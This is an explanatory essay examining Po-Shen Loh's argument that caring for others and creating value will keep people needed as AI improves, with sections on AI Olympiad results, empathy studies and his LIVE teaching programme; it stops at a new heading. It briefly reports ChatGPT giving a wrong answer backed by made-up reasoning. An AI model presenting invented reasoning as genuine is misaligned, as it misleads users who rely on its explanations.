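# Po-Shen Loh on caring for others and creating value as lasting human roles in the age of AI

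## Who Po-Shen Loh is, and his first answer in 2023: invention and solving people's problems

Po-Shen Loh is an American mathematician who, since the arrival of ChatGPT, has travelled from city to city telling students and parents how people can stay useful as artificial intelligence (AI) improves. He works in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, and has taught at Carnegie Mellon University since 2010. Outside the university, people know him best as the former coach of the US team at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for secondary-school students from more than a hundred countries. He now argues that people will still be needed because they care about one another, understand what others need and create value for them. In 2023 he put more weight on the human ability to invent.

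Loh grew up in Wisconsin, won a silver medal for the United States at the 1999 Olympiad, and studied at Caltech, Cambridge and Princeton. In 2002, a friend suggested he apply to be a grader for the US team, but he hesitated because he thought others were better suited, as he recalled in Quanta Magazine's *The Coach Who Led the U.S. Math Team Back to the Top* (2021).

Loh first led the US team at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 2014, but accounts of when he became head coach differ by a year. Cohen (2023), in *The Brilliant Math Coach Teaching America's Kids to Outsmart AI*, gives 2013, while Carnegie Mellon University's *Po-Shen Loh appointed National Lead Coach for the USA International Mathematical Olympiad* (2014) is dated 11 June 2014. The Chinese business outlet Yicai published both years for the same interview, 2013 in the original, 刘 (2026), *四次带队夺得奥赛团体冠军，这位数学家如何看待AI冲击？*,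 and 2014 in the English version, Yicai Global's *All Sectors Must Explain Their Existence and Value to Society*. The IMO's entry for 2013 lists Zuming Feng as US leader and Loh as deputy, and its entry for 2014 lists Loh as leader, so 2013 can only be the year he was appointed, if it is correct at all. He led the team at ten contests, the last in Japan in July 2023. The United States came first in four of them (2015, 2016, 2018 and 2019), having last won in 1994.

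He had warned his employers not to expect this. In *Po-Shen Loh*, a Carnegie Mellon profile, Johnson quotes him predicting that the team would "probably do worse" under him, because he cared less about that year's score than about reading about his students in the *New York Times* twenty years later. He said his teaching had more to do with the responsibility that comes with such skills. His view that ability has a purpose beyond winning therefore predates his interest in AI.

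After becoming national coach, Loh started Expii, a website of free mathematics and science lessons that is now the parent company of his other projects. These have included NOVID, a COVID-19 contact-tracing app designed so that users would protect others by acting in their own interest, and LIVE, an online programme in which teenagers teach mathematics to younger pupils. His speaking tours began in 2021. Cohen put the 2023 tour at 65 cities and 124 lectures, and Loh's website now gives a figure of more than a hundred cities a year. The tours also advertise the company, which sells classes in the skills that Loh tells parents their children will need. Cohen reports that profits from the online school covered the roughly $50,000 cost of the 2023 tour.

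### What he said in 2023

Loh says his own alarm began on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. He told Cohen that he asked it for the prime factorisation of 899, a contest question. The quick way is to notice that 899 is 900 minus 1, or 30² − 1², which factors into 29 × 31. GPT-4 used this difference of two squares without being told to, and showed its working.

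He then looked for a problem ChatGPT could not solve, and settled on finding the largest fraction below ½ whose numerator and denominator are whole numbers from 1 to 10,000. The problem is short but unfamiliar. A fraction a/b falls short of ½ by (b − 2a)/2b. Since b − 2a is a whole number of at least 1, the gap is smallest when b − 2a is 1 and b is as large as possible. This means b must be odd, so the answer is 4,999/9,999. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer, made-up reasoning and an apology. Loh presented both results to audiences on tour. He told them that ChatGPT was "the world's most powerful tool at repeating things" and that its job was to produce the most obvious next word, whereas invention might mean saying something that is not obvious.

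Loh made the positive half of the argument in the Hertz Foundation's *Cultivating Critical Thinkers in the Age of AI* (2023), a profile published on 30 March by the charity that had supported his doctorate. He said that ChatGPT draws on existing knowledge to give reasonable answers, which leaves people "the unreasonable things—the innovations". He saw mathematics as good training for this because it puts students in situations where they do not yet know what to do. Five days later he gave a public talk in Berkeley. Its abstract, SLMath's *Building Human Intelligence at Scale, to Save the Next Generation from ChatGPT* (2023), describes children's job prospects as in "existential danger".

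This was thin evidence about the limits of machines, since one wrong answer shows only what one model could not do that spring. Loh himself placed ChatGPT level with the top 0.1 per cent of the secondary-school students he had taught, according to *ChatGPT's great at maths?*, Ma's report on Loh's visit to Hong Kong. The human advantage he was describing was already narrow, and it depended on machines remaining unable to solve unfamiliar problems.

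His other theme that year was finding out what troubles people. Many readers met his best-known statement of it second-hand. In *Staying Human in the Age of LLMs*, a blog post of 28 May, Wu (2023) quotes Loh as saying that "the future of jobs is figuring out how to find pain points" and that people who make value will always have opportunities. Lawrence Wu took both remarks from Cohen's *Wall Street Journal* article of three days earlier and joined them with an ellipsis. Cohen had heard Loh speak to schoolchildren and asked him afterwards how the message applied to someone in an office. Loh replied with the remark about pain points. The remark about value comes a little later in the article, where Cohen presents it as what Loh tells everyone, including his own three children. Wu agrees warmly with both remarks but adds no further evidence.

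A pain point here is a difficulty that troubles someone and that another person could remove. Loh had been working this way for years. In *Going Beyond Borders with Mathematics*, a profile by the Mathematical Association of America, he describes his work as taking problems "facing real people" and finding odd new ways to solve them. He also credits his doctoral adviser with teaching him to choose his own questions instead of waiting for others to set them. The two halves of his 2023 answer fit together because people can find problems worth solving by paying attention to others, and then invent solutions.

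He made the same two points in a talk to about 300 students and parents at a Californian middle school on 25 August 2023. According to *How to survive the ChatGPT invasion*, a report in the student newspaper The Wildcat Tribune, he called ChatGPT a "pattern-matching engine" that could falter on one-of-a-kind problems, even easy ones. He then turned to empathy, saying that people can understand each other "because my biological hardware is compatible with your operating system". He said they should use this ability to find pain points, since the money they will earn comes from other people. He uses "creating value" to mean addressing a pain point. By the end of the talk, he was using one term, EQ, or emotional intelligence, to cover empathy, pain points and value.

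### Empathy, caring and creating value

Combining them hides a difficulty, because the word EQ covers things that can occur separately. Suppose a tutor sits with a girl who keeps writing that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖. The tutor works out that she reads a fraction as two separate whole numbers, so she adds the tops and then the bottoms. The tutor also notices that she is embarrassed. This is empathy, understanding what another person feels or needs. The tutor wants her to understand the math, too, and would want this even without being paid. That is caring, wanting another person to be better off for their own sake. Finally, the tutor asks her whether ⅖ is more or less than a half. It is less, so by her rule adding a third to a half has made it smaller. She sees that the rule must be wrong, and they convert both fractions to sixths. The tutor has created value because the girl is now better off in her own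 view.

In a good lesson all of this happens at once, which is perhaps why Loh does not separate it. But a swindler who does not care about the child can still have enough empathy to recognize a parent's worry and use it to sell forty lessons the child does not need. A devoted grandfather may badly want the girl to succeed and still just repeat the rule more loudly each time, because he cannot see where she is stuck. A bored tutor may diagnose the mistake correctly and fix it without caring about her.

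A computer program could do what the bored tutor does. Given a list of common mistakes with fractions, it could match ⅖ to the right one and show the comparison with a half. People can disagree about whether the program understands the girl or only sorts her answer, but she learns to add fractions either way. It has therefore created value, though nobody would say such a simple program wanted her to do well.

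Loh's 2023 remark about compatible hardware concerns empathy, and it is an argument by analogy. Having the same kind of body and brain as someone else is one way of knowing how they feel, but people also learn this by listening and reading, and a language model can learn from an enormous written record of human complaints. The analogy gives people an initial advantage, but it doesn't show that a machine can't come to understand feelings as well as they do.

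His line about jobs concerns value, and here the gap is wider. An employer who pays to have a pain point removed is paying for the result, whether a person or a machine delivers it. If a machine can find and fix the problem more cheaply, Loh's promise that people who create value will always have opportunities needs further support. In 2023, his support was that machines were poor at solving new problems and understanding people.

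Caring was the smallest part of his argument. He told the Star Tribune, a Minnesota newspaper, that he wanted "a more thoughtful world", and that "thoughtful" included kindness as well as thinking. He hoped his audience would be kind, but he did not yet offer kindness as a reason others would continue to need them.

### The 2024 Olympiad

The first of his two reasons no longer held within about a year, after AI did well on problems from the contest he knew best. Two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from the 2024 Olympiad, the first after he stepped down as US coach. At seven points per problem, that is 28 out of 42, which met the silver-medal standard. The lowest scorer on Loh's first US team, in 2014, also scored 28 and won silver.

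The Olympiad was close to an ideal test of Loh's 2023 advice that students build on their creativity. National coaches vet the problems beforehand to make sure that nothing similar has appeared anywhere, as he explains in a 2025 interview with the YouTube channel EO, summarised in Weaving Words' *What you must know before AGI arrives* (2026). He had been one of those coaches for ten years, so he had little reason to attribute the result to a machine repeating what it had seen, and he did not do so. TeamDay's *Po-Shen Loh* quotes him as saying in the same interview that four out of six "is more than I can do" and that the creativity in AI "can probably surpass what we can do, too".

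The 2023 answer can no longer be defended by pointing out that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were specialist systems, whereas Loh had been talking about ChatGPT, a general chatbot. By late 2026, OpenAI had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, with Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude. Loh (2026) treats the Navier–Stokes result as a turning point for the profession in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* 刘 reports that Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of the logic. Independent computer checks have since confirmed the proof.

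A better defence is that Olympiad committees or earlier mathematicians had already written down all of these problems and judged them worth solving. Loh's adviser had taught him that choosing the question is a separate skill, and contest scores don't measure it. Finding pain points is the same skill applied to people's lives, so the events of 2024 weakened the second half of Loh's 2023 answer less than the first. The second half was still vulnerable, because it depended on the belief that people understand one another better than machines can, and Loh had just seen a similar belief about invention fail.

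Loh did not drop the older language at once. In May 2025 he told Prothero (2025), in *Want to Prepare Students for Navigating an AI-Driven World?*, that the most useful people stand out by how they respond to "a totally new situation": some people smile and start working it out, and others freeze. This resembles his 2023 answer, except that he was now speaking as an employer comparing job applicants with each other. A taste for unfamiliar problems can still separate one applicant from another when a machine is better at such problems than both, but it no longer explains why he should hire either of them.

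In the same conversation, Loh said schoolteachers will keep their jobs because "nobody will send their kid to a school patrolled by robots". That may or may not prove true, but it depends on what parents want for their children, not on teachers being cleverer or more inventive than machines. On the 2023 tour he had told students to think about what makes humans human and to lean into it as hard as they could. If that was not invention, he still had to explain what it was and why anyone else would need it.

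## The 2025 interview: why would anyone want you on their team?

Loh gave his new answer in August 2025, in the same EO interview where he conceded that AI can be creative. He now says human intelligence is distinctive because "we hopefully care that humans still exist", as Weaving Words quotes him from the captions. According to *The Only Trait for Success in the AI Era*, BriefRead's time-coded summary of the video of the same name, about four and a half minutes in he turns to the more practical question of what would make other people want to work with you.

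The fullest version of his reply is in *Why Kids Must Learn to Grade, Not Just Do*, a summary by TeamDay. "Soon, you're going to have to work together to survive," he says, and the only way to get others to team up with you is to be "authentically and deeply" someone who wants to create value for them. Anyone else is "a bad partner". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI supplies skill, so being good at a task no longer makes a person worth having.
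2. People will still need to team up with one another.
3. They will choose partners who are moved by creating value for them.
4. Nobody can fake that motive for long.
5. So caring is what keeps a person wanted.

Loh says least about the fourth step. The statement "You can't fake this" comes from *The Skill That Matters*, a listener's notes on the video, and seems to be the listener's own wording. But Loh's word "authentically" suggests the same idea, and the argument needs this step because if people could fake the motive indefinitely, charm would work as well as caring.

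Loh's argument also has a gap before its conclusion. He says that caring is the *only* way to be wanted, which means that people who don't care will be turned away, but not that people who do care will be taken on. The devoted grandfather who repeats the fraction rule more loudly cares a great deal, but nobody would hire him as a tutor. Loh's own practice fits the weaker claim, because he also selects for ability. Just before the passage on teams, he describes interviewing students by giving them an unfamiliar mathematics problem, feeding them hints and watching how quickly they turn the hints into a solution.

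He also says that a person can't solve someone else's problem without seeing it through their eyes, and he uses AI to help him do this. After hearing a talented singer in Nashville, he used it to learn how the city's music scene works so that he could picture the singer's situation. If a machine can help him understand a stranger, his argument for a human advantage has to rest on caring rather than empathy.

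### Robots, and what people can read in a face

In a 2026 interview, YesPress' *The Substitute Teacher Who Saw the Future*, Loh extends the first step to manual work. He notes that there are already a lot of humanoid robots, although people used to say that a plumber would be safe from AI. He points to the carmaker Hyundai's purchase of Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, and says he knew at once that Hyundai did not want the robots for dancing. He expects them to "wreak havoc across the blue collar as well".

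Robots suit car plants because the same parts arrive at the same height all day, whereas a plumber works under a different sink each morning, often one that somebody else has repaired badly. Hyundai's purchase is therefore a reason to expect robots on assembly lines, but little evidence of when they will be able to do plumbing. Loh's argument requires only that machines can eventually supply manual skill, whenever that happens.

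In the same interview he explains how people will recognise a partner who cares. He says that some people care whether humanity still exists, that "you can read it from their eyes", and that a robot will never give you that confidence. This is his closest attempt at defending the fourth step, and it is weak. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying or telling the truth. They were right 54 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Most of them were strangers judging a short statement, so the figure may understate what a colleague learns over a year, though that knowledge would come from the year together and have little to do with the eyes.

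Pretence gets harder to keep up over time. Suppose that someone who only pretends to care has a one-in-ten chance each month of being exposed, for example by a mistake that only they know about. After 20 months, only about 12 per cent of pretenders would still be undetected (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The swindler with forty lessons to sell has to keep up the pretence for only one evening. The fourth step therefore depends on the words "for long", and it applies to a business partner or a co-teacher but hardly at all to a salesman or a job interview.

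*When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain study in which people grew more suspicious of a humanoid robot that made errors, especially if it was an expressive conversation partner. That supports Loh for now. But Loh says "never", and the study also suggests that the suspicion depends partly on the errors, which engineers will reduce.

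Reading someone's eyes also mixes up two kinds of concern. In the YesPress interview, Loh says to look for concern for humanity as a whole, while in the EO interview he says to look for concern for the partner. Plenty of people have the first kind without the second.

### Would people rather have a human?

The second and third steps assume that the partner people want is another person. Suppose a baker could have her online orders handled by an AI agent for $200 a month or by a person for $3,000. If they do the job equally well, something else about the person has to be worth $2,800 a month to her, and more if the agent is better at the job. Caring could be worth a lot. She can't watch her assistant all day, and one who wants her to do well will tell her that a supplier is overcharging, even when keeping quiet would be easier. But she is paying for someone who speaks up, and an agent that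 reliably did so would give her most of what she wanted without caring about her.

Some workers already prefer AI to a colleague. Allison Pugh, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, cites a survey by the software company Workday in Bernstein's podcast *AI and Human Connections* (2026). Of 3,500 employees who actively use AI, 37 per cent would rather brainstorm with it than with a colleague, for fear of being judged. Forty per cent often or always choose it because it finishes their tasks faster and doesn't challenge their ideas. The survey covered only people who already use AI, and they were choosing help with a task, not someone to work with for years. Even so, their reasons are awkward for Loh's argument, because a colleague who cares about you is the one most likely to tell you that your idea is bad.

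In the podcast episode *A New Equation* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2026), Loh warns of a drift towards the isolated, AI-dependent future of the film *WALL-E*, in which people live in floating chairs while machines look after them. If that future is possible, people don't strictly have to work together to survive, and the second step is partly a hope about how they will choose to live.

The best evidence on whether a human source matters comes from experiments on comforting people. *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate Than Expert Humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read descriptions of personal experiences and compared replies written by AI with replies written by people. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the human writers were trained crisis responders and even when participants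 knew which replies came from the AI. However, they were judging replies to other people's troubles, not their own.

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received a reply. AI wrote all the replies, and the researchers varied only the label, telling some participants that a human had written theirs. People who believed this found the reply more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and it shrank when participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI. People also tended to choose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement.

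This is about the best evidence there is for Loh's third step, because the words were the same and only the supposed source changed. People do seem to want somebody to be there. But the same result counts against his fourth step. Participants valued caring but couldn't tell that it was missing, since those who felt cared for by a human were reading text that no human had written.

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues had already drawn a more hopeful conclusion about machines in *In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024). Human empathy is tiring, and people give more of it to those who resemble them. AI can express empathy to anyone at any hour without tiring. They acknowledge serious pitfalls, but argue that if its replies leave lonely or frightened people better off, that is a good reason to use it, whether or not it feels anything. Like the fractions program, it can create value without caring. Someone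 awake at four in the morning with nobody to ring may have only an AI to talk to, in which case Loh's question about whom to choose doesn't arise.

Pugh's view is closer to Loh's. For her book *The Last Human Job* she interviewed and observed teachers, therapists, doctors, hairdressers, funeral directors and home health aides. She calls their shared work "connective labor", which means seeing another person and having that person feel seen. One of them was Erin, a hospital chaplain, who visited a furious patient named Hiram. He could not speak and had a breathing tube he didn't want. Erin handed him a box of tissues to throw at the wall. He pulled her towards him instead, and they sat together for fifteen minutes. A few days later, with the tube out, he told her there was nothing like being seen by a stranger at one of the worst moments of your life.

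Hiram's words fit the labelling experiments, since it mattered to him that a person had stayed when she could have gone. Pugh worries about "connective surrender", in which workers who hand such moments to machines lose the ability to manage them. In another Workday survey she cites, 30 per cent of respondents reported less patience for small talk since AI arrived, and trouble reading other people's emotional undertones. Pugh and the experimenters are not answering Loh, but their work bears on his argument because it concerns the preference he takes for granted.

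### Caring because it pays

Loh gives what sounds like a selfish reason for an unselfish motive, which is that people will keep you on their team if you care about them. But if you want their good only for what it brings you, you don't care about them in the sense used here. Aristotle called the result a friendship of utility and observed that it ends when the benefit does. A partner of this kind may be helpful for years. If the baker falls ill and can no longer pay anyone, the difference shows in whether her assistant visits.

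Loh seems to have in mind that people can start something for one reason and continue for another. In the interview he calls making other people happy addictive, and says that it tends to go along with conventional success. A teenager might start tutoring for a selfish reason, such as impressing a university, and by spring be genuinely worried about whether one of her pupils has understood ratios.

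Loh also has a reason for caring about others that does not depend on AI. He noticed that many of the cleverest young people he met were depressed and did not know what to do after graduating. He thought this was because they had spent their lives trying to outdo everyone else, a contest no one can win because there is always someone better. This is an observation about students he met, with no comparison group. But it gives people a reason to change even if AI never takes any jobs, so it may be the stronger part of his advice.

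### Being wanted, being paid and being worth something

Hiram wanted Erin there. Her fifteen minutes created a great deal of value, but the hospital had no way to charge for her visits. Afterwards she had to find a free computer and enter data about her work into three separate systems.

Caring also commands a high price only when it is scarce, and a great many people are capable of it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for home health and personal care aides at $34,900 in May 2024, against $49,500 for all workers, although few jobs depend more on one person's concern for another. Demand from employers is no more encouraging. Korn Ferry's *Is 'Caring' for Workers Taking a Back Seat?* (2025), a consultancy's survey published a month after the EO interview, found that 69 per cent of chief executives and board directors named AI and technical proficiency as the most important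 skills for their companies to address over the next three years. Emotional intelligence had slipped down their list. Loh could reply that they are describing a shortage that AI will soon fill, and he may be right, but people looking for work now face employers with these priorities.

Loh tells would-be social entrepreneurs to solve problems that someone will pay to have solved, and to make a net profit on every person they help. In November 2026 he applied the same thinking to his own profession, telling Yicai Global that society had paid mathematicians because only a few trained people could solve certain problems, and that mathematicians must now rethink what they provide. This is sound advice for one entrepreneur or one profession, but it leaves open how many people can earn a living this way. If everyone becomes a more caring partner, nobody stands out for it, and the number of places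 on teams stays the same. Customers who lose their jobs to machines also have less to spend on getting their problems solved.

Loh is talking about whom others will choose to work with, and he nowhere says that a person's worth depends on being useful. But a listener might hear it that way, since BriefRead summarises him as warning that those who offer no value will be left behind as AI takes over jobs. On that reading, a newborn baby or a man with advanced dementia would be worth less because neither can create value for a team. Kant held that a person has dignity rather than a price, and so can't be exchanged for something equivalent. Loh's own starting point fits this view, since someone who cares that humans still exist does not first ask what each of them contributes. A team of people who cared in his sense would also look after a member who could no longer do anything for them. Even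 so, a speaker who tells rooms full of teenagers to make themselves wanted would do well to add that they matter either way, particularly for those who are already afraid that nobody will pick them.

### What listeners made of it

Most published responses repeat the argument as career advice. *The Skill That Matters* ends with the question of what problem readers care to solve for someone else. WhatJobs, a job board, retells the interview at length in *AI Creativity Raises Questions About the Future of Human Thinking* and invites readers to search its listings. *Why Empathy Not IQ Defines Success in AI Age*, a blog post, adapts the message for product managers, with advice to run small experiments and talk to real users. It also quotes Loh as calling the ability to care and act on it the "only sustainable trait" in the age of AI. The quotation does not appear in the fuller summaries of the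 video, so it is probably the blogger's paraphrase.

The organizations that hosted him are just as positive. *Defining Human Skills for an AI World* (2025), a page by the workforce company Guild about his talk at its Opportunity Summit, concludes that companies win by developing people instead of replacing them. Guild has an interest in its customers believing this. *Thriving in the Age of AI*, a report by the school Concordia Shanghai on a session he led for parents, says that no technology can truly replace independent thinking, genuine understanding and work that delights others.

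The school also lists creativity among the "uniquely human strengths" that students should cultivate, and the product manager's blog includes a version of it among the things humans do uniquely well. Loh opened the EO interview by giving up the claim that creativity is uniquely human. His audiences have added his new message to the reassuring part of his 2023 one, which makes the combination sound safer than he thinks it is. None of these writers asks what happens if the AI partner is cheaper, or whether a caring person can expect to be paid. The approval is nearly unanimous but rather thin, and it comes mostly from people with something to teach, sell or recruit for.

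## The LIVE programme: teaching mathematics as a way of caring for others

Loh has built his online mathematics school, LIVE, around his answer. He explains his reasoning on the "Thought Full" page of his website, where he writes that there is no future for "human cogs in a machine", or for "transactional takers who care only for themselves". Cogs carry out standard procedures, which machines now do for less. Takers fail because, as he said in the EO interview, nobody will want to team up with them. He expects givers to thrive, and describes them as "naturally inspired lifelong learners". He calls them Thought Full, meaning that they love to think and love humanity.

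Loh claims that caring about people gives you a reason to keep learning, and that what you learn makes your care more effective. If the devoted grandfather wants to know why his granddaughter keeps writing that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖, he will have to learn how children misread fractions, and then he can help her.

The first half of this claim would be wrong if takers learned as eagerly as givers, and many seem to. Ambition and curiosity also keep people studying. According to Cohen, Loh himself took to mathematics in middle school because he liked solving problems and doing things his own way. Givers who stop learning would also be evidence against the claim, and the grandfather, who has repeated the same rule for years, seems to be one. Loh needs only the weaker claim that caring is one good reason to learn. That reason may matter more if AI makes skill so easy to come by that ambitious people no longer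 gain from studying.

AI is a bigger threat to the second half. If a phone can show the girl where she went wrong, her grandfather can help by handing her the phone without learning anything himself.

Loh's best-known remark about AI and schoolwork doesn't quite answer this difficulty. In the EO interview, he says that using AI to write your homework is like driving your car one mile for exercise. TeamDay quotes him as saying of the exercise, "You get none." He thinks that writing develops logical reasoning, so students who leave the writing to AI lose that training. This is right about homework, because nobody needs the essay. But if a neighbour a mile away needs her medicine, it makes sense to drive. Caring for someone is often more like delivering the medicine, because what matters most is that the help arrives.

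He has two better replies. One is that students who used to do homework must now learn to grade it, because someone who can't reason can't tell when a machine's advice to a friend is wrong. The other, from a talk at Milton Academy, an American school, is that people who stop learning will be left with "a very smart thing" whose agenda may not match their own. The need to check for mistakes will shrink as machines make fewer of them, but the worry about agendas will remain, because a machine that never makes mistakes could still be serving someone else's interests.

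### How a class works

LIVE began in 2021, after Loh watched pupils lose interest in mathematics lessons on Zoom. Most of its teachers are secondary school pupils. According to LIVE's recruitment page, *Casting Call*, they must be at least 14 and able to solve and explain middle-school contest problems without preparation. They must also be "genuinely nice", according to Carroll's profile of the company, and they go through an interview meant to find people who enjoy helping others. Recruits take an improvised comedy class together before they teach any mathematics.

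In each lesson, two teachers appear on camera before about forty pupils, while two assistants help with the mathematics off camera. A professional actor watches and discreetly advises the teachers on their delivery. The pupils' comments run down the screen as they would on a gaming stream. The teachers put up an unfamiliar problem and ask for ideas, without first showing a worked example. Once the class has worked towards a solution, Loh gives the full explanation in a recorded clip.

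The comedy training teaches a technique for responding to wrong answers. Performers call it "Yes, and", which means finding something to agree with and then adding to it. The girl who wrote ⅖ would be a little behind LIVE's usual pupils, but her mistake is a good example of where the technique could help. A teacher could tell her that her rule is right for basketball, where a player who makes one of her first two shots and one of her next three has made two out of five. The rule fails for half a pizza plus a third of the same pizza, and the class can work out why. Finding the good part of her answer takes quick mathematics as well as kindness, which is why Loh selects for both.

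He also wants pupils to get used to offering unfinished ideas. He told Prothero that someone who waits for a complete solution in a workplace meeting adds nothing to the discussion. In the July 2026 podcast from Carnegie Mellon University, he calls mathematics one of the few "sandboxes" in which students can test their own ideas without real-world consequences.

Prothero notes that some mathematics teachers question this approach because they would teach fundamental skills first. A child who has never learned about common denominators may have no ideas to offer, and brainstorming with forty classmates won't give her any. Experience with LIVE can't settle the disagreement, because the programme teaches contest mathematics to children who mostly have the fundamentals already.

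### What each side gets

An introductory LIVE course costs $499 for 20 hours, or about $25 an hour. The news site Technical.ly reported that the price was around $400 in January 2023 and that some pupils were from China and Saudi Arabia. The company says thousands of students have taken its recorded courses, but it gives no figure for the live ones. LIVE had between 10 and 20 teenage teachers in January 2022 and more than a hundred by March 2023.

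Expii's *Online Math Course Teaching Assistant (TA) Internship* (2022), an early recruitment page, offered the teenagers $7 to $15 an hour, depending on local rules, plus a computer and two monitors. The newer casting call promises "a fair wage" but gives no figure. At today's price, a full class of forty brings in nearly $1,000 an hour, and four teenagers at the top 2022 rate would cost $60. The rest has to pay for the actor, the equipment and the sales staff, and make up for any empty places. Loh says the company uses its profits to give free classes in areas that lack advanced ones, such as rural America and inner cities.

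The teenagers' main reward for teaching is supposed to be coaching that makes them better speakers. They need to talk about something while somebody gives them feedback, and mathematics is the subject they find easiest to talk about, so they train while they teach. Loh calls this "completely different from community service". A volunteer may stop once she has enough hours for her college application, but an exchange can continue as long as both sides benefit, and it can grow without needing more goodwill.

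Loh is scornful about service done for show. The Wildcat Tribune reports him joking about school clubs whose only three members are the president, vice president and secretary, and warning that there is "no shortcut" to emotional intelligence. Yet LIVE advertises its coaching as a "huge advantage" in getting into top colleges, and says that more than half of its teachers who finished high school the previous year went to MIT, Princeton or Harvard. This gives teenagers who start such clubs a strong reason to apply, and the interviewers have to screen them out even though applicants know what the interviewers hope to see.

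People can still care about each other in an exchange, as the tutor in the fractions example showed. But an exchange also works when nobody cares, so we can infer little about the LIVE teachers' motives from how well the programme runs. In the South China Morning Post's *Maths professor aims to captivate learners, make the subject inclusive and exciting*, Loh says that value is measured by what you have done for others, not economically. One student at the talk with the joke about clubs took away a more commercial idea, that if you create value for others, value will always come back to you, though the hospital chaplain Erin might disagree that it always does.

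The coaching is also hard to reconcile with what Loh says about trust. He told the Hertz Foundation that it helps the teenagers "connect with and win over anyone that they want", a skill that the swindler with forty lessons to sell would also want. If people judge from your eyes whether you care, an acting coach can help you look as if you care when you don't. Improvised comedy does make performers listen, since they have to use whatever their partner has just said, but this is practice in empathy, which the swindler already has.

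The free classes are the part of the scheme that most resembles giving, and a lesson Loh taught in December 2025 suggests who might benefit. He took a fourth-grade class (children of about nine or ten) in a poor part of rural South Carolina. As soon as he wrote the equals sign, he heard several of them shouting "25" behind him. YesPress reports that they had no phones and perhaps no internet, and that they spent twenty minutes debating ideas and listening to one another. Loh ranks it among the best classes he has taught and believes there are many more like it. One lesson with a famous visitor can't show how many, but it is a good reason to look for them. The online format is a practical problem, because children without internet at home can take a class only if their school provides the connection.

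### Co-teachers who hire each other

LIVE's teachers change partners every month or two, so someone who stays for a year works closely with six to twelve others. Loh hopes this will produce a high-trust network, whose members know from working together that the others are capable and mean well. He now wants to recruit teachers from anywhere in the world and bring pairs together in person, perhaps in Paris. Remote work already functions well, he says, and "the only issue is who would you hire?" A founder in Korea or Canada who has taught for months with someone in Rwanda or Ethiopia would know whom to call when a job comes up.

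Teaching live in front of forty children is a good test of a partner's ability but a weaker test of whether they mean well. If pretenders each have a one-in-ten chance of being exposed each month, as assumed earlier, a two-month partnership would expose only 19 per cent of them. A year of partnerships would expose about 72 per cent, but only if former partners compare notes.

Loh's economic case rests on the difference in pay between countries. "If you split the difference, both sides win massively," he says. In a made-up example, a company in Boston pays a programmer $100,000 a year, and an equally good programmer in Kigali earns $20,000. If the company hires the second programmer at $60,000, it saves $40,000 and she gains $40,000. These gains don't account for the programmer in Boston who would otherwise have had the job.

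Nothing forces the wage to the middle, either. If ten equally good people in Kigali want the job, one of them will probably take it for $25,000. The high-trust network could help here, because a company that knows one of the ten from months of shared teaching won't readily replace her with a stranger. Trust would then affect how much she earns as well as whether she gets the job.

Now suppose an AI agent can do the same programming for $5,000 a year. The company has no reason to pay her $60,000, and she won't leave a $20,000 job for $5,000. The company saves $95,000 by using the agent, while she gains nothing and may soon lose her current job. They can still reach a deal if she offers something the agent doesn't, such as knowing what Rwandan customers need and having the company's trust to act on it. If that is worth $50,000 a year to the company, they could agree on a salary of $35,000 and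 gain $15,000 each. The gain now depends on the value of her judgement and trustworthiness, and no longer on the difference in programmers' pay.

This is a particular problem for Loh, because he says in the same interview that AI will take away the "stable life" people wanted. If he is right, the large gains from hiring across borders may not last long enough for today's fourteen-year-olds to benefit. His other suggestion is more convincing. He expects thoughtful people who know one another to look for pain points together, and some of them to start businesses. Two partners could share the profits of a business even if AI did most of its work.

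Loh's company already provides a small example of cross-border hiring. In *Malaysia Opportunities*, LIVE advertises part-time remote jobs to Malaysians and promises to recommend good workers for posts in the United States, such as schoolteaching. This is close to what Loh has in mind, except that the trust is between an employer and its staff instead of between co-teachers. But the jobs include answering customers by text, designing graphics and editing short videos, all of which AI can increasingly do.

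### Does it work?

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of LIVE, and there are no outside figures on how much its pupils learn, whether they or their teachers become kinder, or how many co-teachers later work together. The public evidence comes mostly from the company and from Loh's comments to reporters. Loh sells the programme he recommends, and his sales material claims that "If we can't make your kid love hard math, nobody can."

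The college results don't supply the missing evidence, because LIVE picks teenagers who already win contests, and many of them would have reached MIT without it. The teachers' kindness can't show that the programme teaches kindness either, because the interviews, if they work, select people who are already kind. Loh believes that pupils acquire a love of helping from role models, and that no philosophy book could give it to them. He may be right, but to show it he would have to compare LIVE's pupils with similar children who had different teachers.

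On the Thought Full page, Loh says that reasoning about an imprecise system is hard, so nobody can prove with high confidence that any one approach is best. He adds, "Not like Effective Altruism", the movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. This is a little unfair to effective altruists, many of whom write at length about how uncertain they are. His humility is also a reason to measure results, since it implies that people running a well-intentioned programme could easily be wrong about its effects.

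LIVE would not be hard to test fairly. When more teenagers pass the interview than the programme can take, it could choose among them by lottery, and do the same for children applying for free places. A year later, researchers from outside the company could compare those who got in with those who didn't on how they handle an unfamiliar problem and whether they help a struggling classmate when it won't go on an application.

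## The September 2026 essay: people who love humanity should steer AI

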